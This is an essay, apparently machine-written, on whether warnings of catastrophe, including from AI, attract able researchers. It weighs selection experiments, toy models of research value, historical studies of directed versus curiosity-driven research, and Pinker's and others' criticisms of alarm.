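# Does the threat of catastrophe draw talented people to solve problems? The arguments and the evidence

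## What is claimed and how it could be tested

Scientists who expect a disaster often say so in public, and many of them hope the warning will draw able people to solve the problem. People have hoped for this with nuclear weapons, famine, the ozone layer and pandemics, and now hope for it with artificial intelligence. Others doubt that it works, either because they think problems are solved by people who work on them calmly, or because they think a loud warning can draw talented people into work that makes the danger worse.

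Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a press conference that October, he said that nobody knows how to avoid catastrophic outcomes from AI, and so "our best young researchers, or many of them, should work on AI safety", meaning work intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Within minutes of that remark, he also said that all the advances in neural networks came out of basic research driven by curiosity (University of Toronto, *In his words*, 2024). The two statements are compatible, since a field may now need something different from what built it, but they suggest different ideas of how hard problems get solved.

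Alarm means a public or private warning that a catastrophe is likely enough to require action now. Research effort means the people, hours and money that go into a problem, not the progress made on it. Talent means unusual ability at research. Researchers can't observe talent directly, so they use proxies such as citations, prizes or a person's earlier record.

### Five links

The claim that alarm solves problems is really five claims in a row:

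1. People believe the alarm.
2. Some of those who believe it enter the field.
3. The people who enter are able.
4. They work well, and on the part of the problem that matters.
5. The danger falls because of their work.

People don't automatically believe warnings of catastrophe. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, who has advised clients on risk communication for more than forty years, writes that a catastrophe that is both awful and unlikely gives people two conflicting cues, and they tend to focus on one and ignore the other. They treat an extremely unlikely catastrophe as impossible. They may also deny a catastrophe that frightens them too much, in which case a stronger warning deepens their denial.

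People can also believe the warning and still not act. Sandman lists those who think nothing can be done, those who think nothing they do could matter, and those who do not see the problem as theirs. He recalls campaigning in the 1980s for a freeze on nuclear weapons. His audiences agreed that the arms race might end in mass extinction, but they feared Soviet domination more. Sandman draws on professional experience with the general public and does not estimate how common each response is. The obstacles may be much smaller for the few people whose entry would matter, because a researcher who can see a way to work on a problem has a reason to try that other citizens lack.

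The other steps in the argument can fail too. A field can fill up with people who could not find a place elsewhere. Talented newcomers can do excellent work on a side question because it suits their training. Good research can go unused, and a danger can recede for reasons unrelated to research.

People on every side of the argument treat evidence for one link as if it covered all five. A graph of rising headcount is evidence that people entered the field, but not that they were able. A list of brilliant recruits is evidence of ability only among those listed, and it doesn't establish whether they made the difference. A fall in the danger is not evidence that alarm contributed to it. Sceptics make the same mistake when they cite surveys in which frightened people lose hope, because those surveys measure the public's response to fear, and a few dozen specialists might have responded quite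 differently.

### An invented example

Suppose that 100 researchers work on some danger and that an alarm brings in 100 more, each half as productive as those already there. (These numbers are invented.) The headcount doubles, but total effort rises by only 50%, from 100 units to 150, where one unit is what an established researcher gets done. Average output per head falls from 1 unit to 0.75. A study that compared the average quality of work before and after the alarm would therefore find a 25% decline, even though the field was getting 50% more done.

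The same alarm could also send some people into work that increases the danger, perhaps because they conclude that the feared technology must be powerful and therefore worth having, or that their own side had better get it first. If 30 fully productive people do this, and each unit of their work cancels one unit of protective work, the net gain falls from 50 units to 20. With 50 such people it is zero, and with 80 the world is 30 units worse off than it would have been without the alarm. Even then, the protective field still has its 100 recruits, so anyone who looked only at that field would call the alarm a success.

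In general, if *n* newcomers of productivity *q* join the protective work and *b* people of productivity *p* join the dangerous work,

net gain = *nq* − *kbp*

where *k* is the number of units of protective work that it takes to undo one unit of dangerous work. The example set *k* at 1. If *k* is 2, then 25 fully productive builders are enough to cancel all 100 newcomers. The first term is hard enough to estimate, but *k* is usually a guess.

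*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it brings forward the means to engineer deadly viruses. In Clancy's model, the benefits outweigh the new dangers if those dangers add less than roughly 0.15% to yearly mortality and cannot end civilisation. Once he allows for the end of civilisation, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. Specialists put the yearly risk of extinction at 140 times the figure from "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on short-range predictions. With the specialists' numbers, one version of the model implies that science should not be sped up at all, provided that the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The paper is about science as a whole rather than alarm, but if informed people can differ by a factor of 140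 on one input, a careful count of recruits will not settle whether an alarm did good.

### Who joins, and how well they work

An alarm could raise a field's output by changing who joins it, which is a selection effect. It could also change how well the same people work, which is a performance effect. The invented example included only selection. If the alarm also made the 100 established researchers 10% more productive, that would add 10 units. If it made them hurried and careless, output could instead fall by 10 units.

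*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44% when the Safelite Glass Corporation began to pay its workers by the piece. Theory predicts a rise both because the same workers try harder and because the firm attracts more able ones. A single before-and-after figure combines these effects, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Experimenters can separate the effect of selection from the effect of effort by randomising twice. *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with primary teachers in Rwanda. The team first randomly assigned whole labour markets to advertise either performance pay or a fixed wage. Once the new teachers were in their schools, the team held a surprise second draw, which moved some who had applied for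 a fixed wage to performance pay, and vice versa. The team could then measure the effect of effort by comparing teachers who had answered the same advertisement but now had different contracts, and the effect of selection by comparing teachers who had the same contract but had answered different advertisements. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.20 standard deviations in total, of which 0.16 came from teachers' effort.

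Selection can matter much more than that. In 2010 the Zambian government set out to hire two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied the recruitment posters by district, with some promising a career in the civil service and others a chance to serve the community. Everyone hired then received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, after which the two groups saw the job's career benefits in much the same way. Any later difference in their work therefore came from who had applied. Recruits from the career-poster districts made 29% more household visits than the others, and the share of underweight children under five in their areas fell by 25%.

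The career poster drew applicants who were on average more talented and less concerned for others. Among the most talented applicants, however, concern for others was equally high under both posters, and the hiring panels chose from this group. Had the panels chosen at random, they might have hired more skilled but less committed people. Selection matters for warnings of catastrophe too, because a warning changes only who applies, and employers and funders decide who gets in.

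Neither experiment involved a catastrophe or researchers, but their design could be adapted to test the effect of alarm. Such a test would recruit researchers with an alarming notice in some places and a plain one in others, brief all of them identically on arrival, and then follow their work.

### What would have happened anyway

The effect of an alarm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If 40 of the 100 newcomers in the invented example would have come anyway, the alarm contributed 30 units, not 50. A full account would also subtract the losses to the fields that newcomers left. For example, a malaria researcher who moves to a more frightening disease leaves a gap in malaria research.

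Historical cases seldom show what people would have done without the threat, because a threat usually comes with other things that could draw them in, most often money. *Crisis Innovation*, a review of research in emergencies, reports that the office that ran civilian war research in the United States began in June 1940 with eight people and grew into a 1,500-person agency with a budget in the billions. People who want to repeat that success often invoke the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb, although it was one part of a much broader effort. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) makes this point and also cautions about generalising from that war to other settings. Conscription makes motives even harder to identify. A physicist who joined a weapons laboratory in 1942 may have feared a German victory, needed the salary, preferred a laboratory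 to the infantry, or wanted to work with the best people in the subject, and the personnel file would look much the same in each case.

Prestige is harder to control for than money. In a telephone interview recorded just after he heard about his Nobel Prize, Hinton said he hoped it might make people take his fears more seriously (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). In his *Banquet speech* (2024), he called for urgent research on how to stop machines more intelligent than people from wanting to take control. A student who chose AI safety the following year might have been responding to his warning or to the prestige of the prize.

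A subtler problem is that a technical advance can attract people for reasons other than the danger it creates. For years most people in AI told Hinton that neural networks would never work. When the networks did work, their success made the danger believable and the field exciting and well paid at the same time.

Some comparisons still help. If more people enter a field after a warning but before any money appears, that is some evidence that the warning drew them. The case for the warning is weaker if a field with new money and no alarm grows just as fast as one with both. Surveys that ask people why they moved are also useful, although people who have made a sacrifice may prefer to remember a noble reason for it.

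### Why averted disasters look like false alarms

When people act on a warning and prevent a disaster, the record afterwards looks just as it would if there had never been a danger. This is why people can still argue over whether the year-2000 computer bug was an averted catastrophe or a scare.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European series on early warnings, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that governments regulated a risk that was not real. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later science gave high confidence that the suspected danger was absent. Four cases met this standard: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. One of the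 real risks was acid rain, which critics had said posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations in the east.

Four out of 88 can't be read as the rate at which warnings prove false, because Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution, left out scares that no government acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Many plain false alarms belong in that group. Their count does show that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is weak evidence that it was one. It gives little support to the claim that warnings draw people to a problem, since a risk can be real even if no researcher entered the field because of a warning.

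The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say that the warning prevented it, and the lack of a disaster cannot prove them wrong. Researchers can settle the matter by checking whether a group that ignored the warning suffered, or by measuring the danger before and after people acted on the warning.

### Three views, and what would favour each

One view is that high stakes attract the best researchers, because a credible warning gives able people a reason to leave comfortable work and a purpose for which some will accept lower pay. If so, more people should enter the field after the warning but before funding increases, and they should have stronger records than the field's usual entrants. They should also have helped end the danger, though evidence of this is the hardest to find.

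Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think dangers should be treated as problems to be solved. They favor quiet problem-solving, that is, work on a tractable problem out of curiosity, craft or ordinary duty, without appeal to catastrophe. They think alarm wastes limited attention and brainpower or directs them at the wrong threat. This view gains support if the people who solved past problems were already working on them before anyone raised the alarm, or if researchers who changed subject because of alarm did worse work than before.

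The third view is that alarm recruits people to build what they were warned about. Saying that a technology could decide the fate of the world advertises it, and rivals who hear the warning may conclude that they must build it first. The builders' own letters, founding documents and careers might show whether the warning motivated them, and whether they were more numerous or more talented than the people it led to work on protection. An alarm could have this effect even if it also did everything the people who raised it hoped, so the second term in the formula needs its own evidence.

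## The case that high stakes attract the best researchers

Some able people like important problems, and a warning of catastrophe may lead them to work on preventing it. Others may decide that they could do more good in this work than in their present job, accept less money for work they believe in, or notice that the rest of their discipline is about to move into the area. Any of these motives could draw talented people even if the others were weak.

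### The important problems of a field

In *You and Your Research* (1986), the mathematician Richard Hamming tried to explain why a few scientists do great work while equally able colleagues do not. He had run the computing machines at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and then spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. He advised working on important problems, because people who don't are unlikely to do important work.

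Richard Hamming used to eat lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs. He asked them what the important problems of their field were, then which of these they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important. They stopped welcoming him. That autumn one of them, Dave McCall, told Hamming he had thought about the remark all summer. McCall soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard the others mentioned in scientific circles again. The story is an odd one to rest the case on, though, because McCall also told Hamming that he had not changed his research.

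Hamming thought that committed people of lesser ability achieve more than gifted people who dabble. He compared the effect of commitment to compound interest, and said that if two people are equally able, the one who works ten percent more will end up producing more than twice as much. If that is even roughly right, a warning that made a field's existing members care more would greatly increase their output, even if it attracted no one new. But the figure was an impression, not a measurement, and Hamming admitted that he had never asked the people who did not do great work whether the struggle was worth it.

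Hamming's definition of importance weakens the case for recruiting researchers by describing a catastrophe. He considered a problem important only if "you have a reasonable attack", however large its consequences. Whoever solved time travel, teleportation or antigravity could expect a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, but nobody at Bell worked on them, and Hamming thought they were right not to. By his standard, a threat to all of humanity is not an important research problem until somebody can see how to start working on it.

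A warning could still do some good before then. Hamming observed that great scientists keep in mind ten to twenty important problems they can't yet solve, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. A warning might add a danger to that list years before anyone had a method for dealing with it. But Hamming resisted crash jobs because they used up the computing time he wanted for many small, important problems. He also thought fame had damaged some of the best scientists he knew, since after a great success they would only work on great problems and neglected the small ideas that grow into large ones.

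### What one more researcher would achieve

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who write about threats to humanity's survival, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, compare problems by what an extra person or dollar would accomplish. They consider the scale of a problem, its tractability (how much of it more work would solve) and its neglectedness (how few people are on it already). In one common version,

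value of one more researcher = *S* × *T* × *N*

where *S* is the good done by solving the whole problem, *T* is the share of the problem solved for each 1% increase in effort, and *N* is the percentage by which one more researcher increases the effort.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people this century, which is 80 million expected deaths. Only 200 people work on it, and doubling their number would cut the danger by a tenth. The 200 newcomers would then prevent 8 million expected deaths, or 40,000 each. Suppose also that a disease will kill 50 million people over the same century and already has 20,000 researchers. If doubling their number halved the deaths, each newcomer would save 1,250 people. A newcomer to the neglected danger would therefore do 32 times as much good in expectation, even though that problem is five times harder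 to make progress on.

This reasoning is strongest for the most able researchers. A researcher five times as productive as the average newcomer would prevent 200,000 expected deaths in the neglected field and 6,250 in the other, so the difference between the two fields is five times as large for her. That assumes she would be equally exceptional in the new field, but someone who is five times better than her peers at virology may be ordinary at something else.

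The example is very sensitive to the chance of the catastrophe. If that chance is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, each newcomer prevents 400 expected deaths, and the disease is the better choice. The argument also weakens as the field grows. If each further doubling of the field again prevented 8 million expected deaths, someone who joined once there were 10,000 researchers would prevent only about 800. If the alarm kept attracting researchers, the next able person would at some point have a good reason to work on something else, but people who had built their careers on the alarm might be slow to say so.

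People who make this argument often count future generations as well, which makes the estimated benefits much larger. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to humanity, cites a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that research on detecting and deflecting asteroids could save a year of human life for $2.50. Extinction by asteroid is very improbable, but the figure is so low because it includes all the people who would otherwise never live. In Clancy's more extreme example, a one-in-a-trillion chance that people will colonise the galaxy and sustain a population a billion times larger for billions of years is worth at least a million years of everyone's welfare today.

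Discounting the future even slightly removes most of this value. Clancy calculates that, with incomes growing by 1% a year, a discount rate of 0.05% makes the future worth about 19,000 years of present welfare. A rate of 1.4% reduces that to 95 years, a 200-fold drop, yet most people would have trouble forming an opinion about the difference between the two rates. A warning based on such calculations will probably recruit people who already find them persuasive. There may be many good researchers among them, but the calculation is about where people should work, and able people choose their work for many other reasons.

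### Less money for work that matters

Economists have a simpler account of why purpose might attract workers, which is that it is a form of pay. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), model an employer who hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, and bears a personal cost of *e*²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it offers a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. A worker who also values success for its own sake, by an amount *θ*, does best by choosing

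*e* = *b* + *θ*

The bonus and the purpose are interchangeable here, so an employer can pay a committed worker less. If the employer values success at *π* (with *π* above *θ*) and the worker has no good offer elsewhere, the best bonus is (*π* − *θ*)/2. If *π* is 0.6, a worker who doesn't care about the purpose (*θ* = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and the project succeeds 30% of the time, while a worker with a *θ* of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and it succeeds 40% of the time. When workers do have good offers elsewhere, the employer has to compete with them, but can still lower the bonus by the full value of *θ*.

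A researcher might earn $200,000 at a company and value the purpose of a protective project at $60,000 a year. She would be just as well off on the project at $140,000, so a salary of $145,000 would attract her, but not an equally good colleague who is indifferent to the purpose. The low salary therefore helps the project select people who want it to succeed, which is useful when it can't easily monitor their work.

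Suppose a more able colleague earns $300,000 and cares as much as the first. She would need $240,000 to join, so she stays where she is, and the project gets the less able of two equally committed people. To attract her at $145,000, a warning would have to raise the value she puts on the purpose from $60,000 to more than $155,000. Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able, so their model explains why purpose selects people who care, but not whether those people are the best. Economists have since tested purpose against pay in field experiments, and in the Zambian one the career poster drew the more able applicants.

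A salary that rose with ability would solve part of the problem. The project could offer the second colleague $245,000, which is still well below her market salary. But this requires money and an employer who can recognise talent, so even if this argument is right, a warning may not attract the most able people until someone funds the work.

In the model, the worker enjoys the purpose only if the project succeeds, so a warning of catastrophe can put her off if it makes success seem unlikely. The researcher who values the purpose at $60,000 a year may value success at $120,000 and give it an even chance. If a more frightening warning doubles the value she puts on success to $240,000 but also persuades her that the chance is only one in ten, the purpose is worth $24,000 to her and she turns the job down. People who only want to be able to say that they tried would respond differently, and Besley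 and Ghatak mention the satisfaction of personal involvement as one reason to join an organisation instead of sending it money.

### Everyone arriving at once

Researchers who enter a new field find few journals that will take their papers, few colleagues who can judge them and few jobs for their students. Suppose a hundred researchers would each move to a new problem if forty others did, but would damage their careers by moving alone. They may all privately believe that the problem matters and still stay where they are, because none can be sure what the others will do.

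A conspicuous event can break this deadlock, since everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. Researchers can then expect funding and students to follow, funders can expect applications, and students can expect jobs. Clancy suspects that this is why science responds to crises more than in proportion to their size. I find this the most attractive argument for public alarm, at least as it applies to talent, because it only requires able people with plenty of other options to be confident that the field will exist in ten years, without anyone having to be especially afraid or altruistic.

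The budgets of the US National Institutes of Health fit his suggestion. Between 1980 and 2010, funding for most of the institutes changed little relative to the others. The major exception was the institute that covers infectious disease, whose funding rose sharply in the 1980s in response to AIDS and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. The second increase is better evidence of alarm's effect because the feared catastrophe had not happened, although the anthrax letters of 2001 had been a small, deadly example. However, budgets don't show whether the researchers who came were talented.

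A shared emergency doesn't always produce a coordinated response. In April, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Procaccia (2020) wrote that probably hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers in the United States had the desire and knowledge to help. Research priorities had not shifted dramatically across all disciplines, and he thought a lack of coordination might be one reason. It may have been too early to expect such a shift. But few events have been as conspicuous as the pandemic, and a scientist in a distant discipline could know that everyone was alarmed without knowing what she should do.

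Changing research topics is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health to estimate that getting scientists to make even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of money. He also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to bring talent to a neglected danger, but Myers measured the effect of money. If alarm attracts talent mainly because it leads funders to offer such grants, then its effect is indirect, and a funder who had never heard the alarm could attract the same talent with the same grants.

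### Fear as a motive

Steven Pinker has argued that constant talk of doom makes people give up. Émile Torres suggests in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that worry might instead move people to donate, to vote for leaders who think beyond the next election, or to take a degree in philosophy, ecology or computer science. Pinker also draws on the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's theory of "collapse anxiety", which holds that fear of civilisation's collapse is a major reason why Americans are not happier. Torres objects that there seem to be no data behind this theory. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to a 2013 survey Pinker also mentions, which linked pessimism about the future with looking after one's own.

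In a long reply to Pinker, Torres offers mostly personal evidence that fear motivates people. Realising how much humanity could lose, and how new some of the risks were, inspired Torres to enter the field and contribute to its literature. There is no reason to doubt this, and it shows that fear can draw a scholar into the field. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because people who left the field because it depressed them don't usually contribute to its literature. Someone with Torres's interests might also have found the subject without the fear.

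Torres also cites Bostrom's conjecture that scholars had paid so little attention to human extinction partly because the topic is depressing. If Bostrom was right, the facts that make the problem important also keep people away from it, which would count against the view that alarm attracts talent. Torres notes that Ord and others have tried to counter this by writing about "existential hope", meaning how good the future could be if humanity avoids disaster. Campaigners who used this idea would still tell people that the stakes were high, but they would rely much less on fear.

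### Cautious careers and unprecedented dangers

Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* gives a reason to think that even if alarm attracts many able, committed people, they might search for solutions in the wrong way. Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically try solutions close to those they already expect to work, from "hot" searches, in which they try distant ones. Cold searches are often sensible. But threats to humanity's survival, especially those from new technology, have little or no track record from which to build a model, and Currie thinks that making progress on them requires more hot searching than science now encourages.

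The obstacles Currie describes are ordinary features of a scientific career. Researchers need their peers' approval to publish and win grants, and funders prefer projects with goals fixed in advance. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. He cites a *Nature* editorial that says only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, which gives them good reason to avoid risky research. Scientists who point out the dangers of their own field's technology also risk making the field look illegitimate, which can quickly drive away funding and new researchers.

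Currie calls his argument informal and accepts that there are exceptions, some of them glaring. *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (Bhattacharya and Packalen, 2020) reaches a related conclusion with an economic model. It attributes the slowing of scientific progress to changed incentives, above all the growing use of citations, over five decades, as the main way to judge scientists. A newcomer who cares deeply about preventing a catastrophe still needs citations to get a job, and caring may even make her more cautious if losing the job would mean she could no longer work on the problem.

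The coordination that helps a public alarm start a field could make this worse. If everyone learns at the same time which subject will grow, they may also learn which approach the first large funder likes, and crowd into it. On Currie's account, a community can still search widely when each member is cautious, provided its members start from very different places. A hundred careful people from twenty disciplines might explore a wider range of ideas than a hundred from one, so long as funders don't require them all to write the same kind of proposal.

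## The case for quiet problem-solving

Critics of alarm often claim both that it is unnecessary and that it does harm. They consider it unnecessary because researchers would solve dangerous problems anyway, out of curiosity or in the course of their ordinary work. Either claim can be true without the other. A warning could be needless but harmless, or it could be the only thing that gets a problem solved and still frighten millions of people who can do nothing about it. The first claim depends mostly on the history of discovery, and the second on where people and money go after a warning.

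### Curiosity and its uses

Abraham Flexner was the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which gave scholars time to think and almost no duties. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), he recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner told him that Marconi's share in radio was practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, and neither had thought about how the waves might be used.

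Flexner wrote as war approached, and he admired scientists who "ignored the factors that would, if attended to, paralyze them". But he chose cases in which curiosity had led to useful results. He admits that the waste looks prodigious but argues that it is nothing compared with the benefits of bacteriology. He doesn't measure the waste or the benefits.

Later in the essay, Flexner gives a more complicated account. Paul Ehrlich, who as a student had played with dyes for no reason he could explain, eventually set out to treat syphilis and kept at it until he found a drug. Frederick Banting set out to treat diabetes and found insulin. Both men had practical goals, and Flexner says they succeeded because others had already accumulated enough "useless" knowledge. If so, curiosity produces knowledge that somebody then has to apply, and a warning might be quite useful at that second stage.

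Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that nobody can steer research. He imagines a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide up the pieces and work apart, they make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. They do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If a supervisor directed every move, the team could do no more than one person could. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results. Each also looks for a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard, since one that is too hard wastes their abilities entirely.

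Polanyi's argument is against orders, and a warning still lets scientists choose their problems. If someone tells the puzzlers that one corner has to be finished by midnight, they can still judge whether their pieces belong there. Polanyi himself allows that in an emergency all scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest. But his argument, like Hamming's, does count against a warning that draws people to a problem they have no means of solving.

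Polanyi also gives an example that casts doubt on efforts to direct researchers to neglected problems. In 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved more attention. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, with negligible effect as far as he could tell. The chemists' call for a strong school of analytic chemistry never reached him, though he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. But the committees were looking for gaps in knowledge, and a danger to the public may be easier to identify.

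The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader argument for the growth of knowledge. In a passage Pinker quotes, Deutsch points out that before people could make fire, some must have died of exposure on top of the fuel that would have saved them. The weather killed them, but Deutsch's deeper explanation is "lack of knowledge". Civilisations that fell to plague or bad harvests could have survived with better medicine or farming. On this view, the best protection against disaster is for people to learn more about everything.

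The argument works best for dangers that nobody has foreseen, because nobody can raise an alarm about those. It works less well for a danger with a deadline, because the knowledge needed to stop it may come too late. For example, people froze for a very long time before anyone learned to light a fire. If a threat will arrive in twenty years, the general growth of science does not guarantee that somebody will find the particular knowledge needed to stop it by then.

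Knowledge pursued for its own sake can also create danger. Flexner notes that chemists isolated chlorine with no thought of war, and he blames its later use on politicians and soldiers. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director of the Princeton institute, writes that Flexner unintentionally enabled the nuclear revolution by founding the institute. Flexner hired Albert Einstein, one of his first appointments, to think about whatever he liked, yet in August 1939 Einstein chose to write to President Roosevelt to warn him and urge him to start an atomic bomb project.

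### Two attempts to count

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much inventions owe to undirected research, and they came to opposite conclusions.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined 20 recent weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes and a cargo aircraft. Teams of specialists looked for science and technology that earlier equipment for the same job had not used, then traced each advance back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months. Together they documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

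The results favoured directed work. About 61% of the events aimed to meet the requirements of a specific system, and over 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The teams attributed only a few events to basic science. For most of the systems, they found 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945, and the improvement came from combining many of them.

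The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a response from a research institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. It found that all five originated in "nonmission" research, meaning work done to understand something without special regard for its use. About 70% of the events it traced were nonmission research, and these were most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

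The two studies disagree partly because they covered different periods. Hindsight counted nothing from before 1945, while TRACES went back to the middle of the nineteenth century. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty years or more. A study that looked back only about twenty years was therefore bound to miss a lot of the undirected research.

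The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much the twenty-year window matters. Twenty years before the innovation, researchers had already completed 70% of the nonmission events but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 of 100 events were nonmission, the window would leave 21 of those and between 19 and 30 of the others, so the nonmission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is a large drop, but nonmission events would still be far more than a handful, so the window cannot be the whole explanation.

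The choice of cases probably accounts for much of the rest. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they left out everything both had relied on, such as Newton's laws. TRACES chose civilian inventions that were new in kind and stopped counting when each was introduced, before most of the engineering that improves a product. Hindsight kept counting, and 60% of its events for Minuteman II came after development had begun. The results also depended on classification, because a researcher could reasonably put the first demonstration of a new concept under either heading. Each agency also got a result that supported its own budget.

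Both studies began with successes, so neither measured how much research of either kind led nowhere. Both also gave every event equal weight, which is a problem because one of the few events that Hindsight credited to basic science was the invention of the transistor. According to the final report, people "unversed in wave mechanics" probably could not have invented it. The report also warns against drawing conclusions about the value of knowledge as a whole.

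Hindsight's findings give limited support to either side of the argument about alarm, because people can do directed research without being frightened. An engineer who improved a guidance system in 1958 may have been as calm as Hertz. But the military departments spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and it is hard to imagine them getting that much without fear of the Soviet Union. Much of what Hindsight recorded may have been quiet problem-solving that was funded because of alarm. If so, individual engineers did not need alarm to motivate them, though it was an important reason their jobs existed.

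The two studies fit Flexner's more complicated account. Giving people a definite problem seems to speed up the use of basic knowledge that already exists. If that knowledge is missing, a warning may only recruit people to wait for a discovery that somebody else will make for other reasons. Anyone deciding whether an alarm is needed would first want to know whether the field has the basic knowledge, and its researchers may disagree about that.

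### How a warning could do damage

An unnecessary alarm might still be worth having as insurance, unless it does harm. In his 2018 essay, Pinker argues that such alarms do harm, first because false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He blames fears of a mythical "missile gap" for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and notes that the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein might be developing nuclear weapons. He adds that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first partly because they want to keep them for other supposed threats, such as cyberattacks.

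The governments in these examples feared an enemy, and attacking an enemy is an obvious response. With a natural hazard such as an asteroid, there is nobody to attack, so a false alarm would probably waste money and some careers, which is bad but not catastrophic. The examples are more worrying for technologies that rival states could build, because a warning about the technology easily becomes a warning about the rival.

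Pinker also argues that people have a limited supply of resources, brainpower and anxiety. Climate change and nuclear war are unmistakable threats, he writes, and adding exotic scenarios to the list "can only dilute the sense of urgency". Psychologists have found that people judge small probabilities badly and tend to treat two events as equally likely if they can imagine both equally well, so they may worry about a science-fiction plot as much as about a real hazard.

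This argument awkwardly assumes that a sense of urgency about real threats is worth something, because otherwise diluting it would be no loss. Pinker is therefore objecting here to misplaced alarm. His claim about brainpower, for which he gives no figures, depends on who would switch fields, since a philosopher who gave up the theory of reference for asteroid defence would leave no gap in climate research.

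He thinks fatalism is the greatest danger. People who conclude that humanity is doomed have no reason to give up the convenience of fossil fuels or to press governments about nuclear weapons. But the 2013 survey he relies on, which linked pessimism with looking after one's own, measured both at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the pessimism caused the withdrawal.

Pinker also distrusts the numbers behind many warnings. Nobody can rerun history thousands of times to see how often civilisation collapses, so he thinks a probability of one in a thousand only expresses somebody's confidence. He expects such estimates to be too high, because frightening events come to mind easily and because predicting disaster sounds serious, while not predicting it sounds complacent. This is a good reason to distrust the figures, and the 140-fold disagreement in Clancy's paper gives it some support.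 But it doesn't show that the danger is small. Pinker refers to scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities", and an unknown probability might be large.

Taylor Dotson makes a more limited objection in *Unsustainable Alarmism*. When a flood or tornado is coming, people drop their political disputes and stack sandbags. But during a long danger, such as climate change or the later years of COVID-19, talk of catastrophe loses its effect. It also implies that anyone who doesn't respond is stupid or wicked, which makes it harder to negotiate with them. Dotson is writing about politics, but the point could also apply to research. If the useful discoveries come twenty or thirty years before the invention, as in TRACES, researchers will have to keep working long after the public has stopped being frightened.

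### Careers that need the danger

A warning that does attract able people can have another drawback, because those people then earn their living from the danger. In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the writer Alexey Guzey repeats a remark he attributes to Patrick MacKenzie, that you give someone a problem as a project if you want it solved and as a job if you don't. A department with a permanent problem reports progress every year, but also says the problem has become more pressing and asks for more staff. Guzey thinks people who have built a career on one risk to humanity will find it very hard to believe the risk has gone away.

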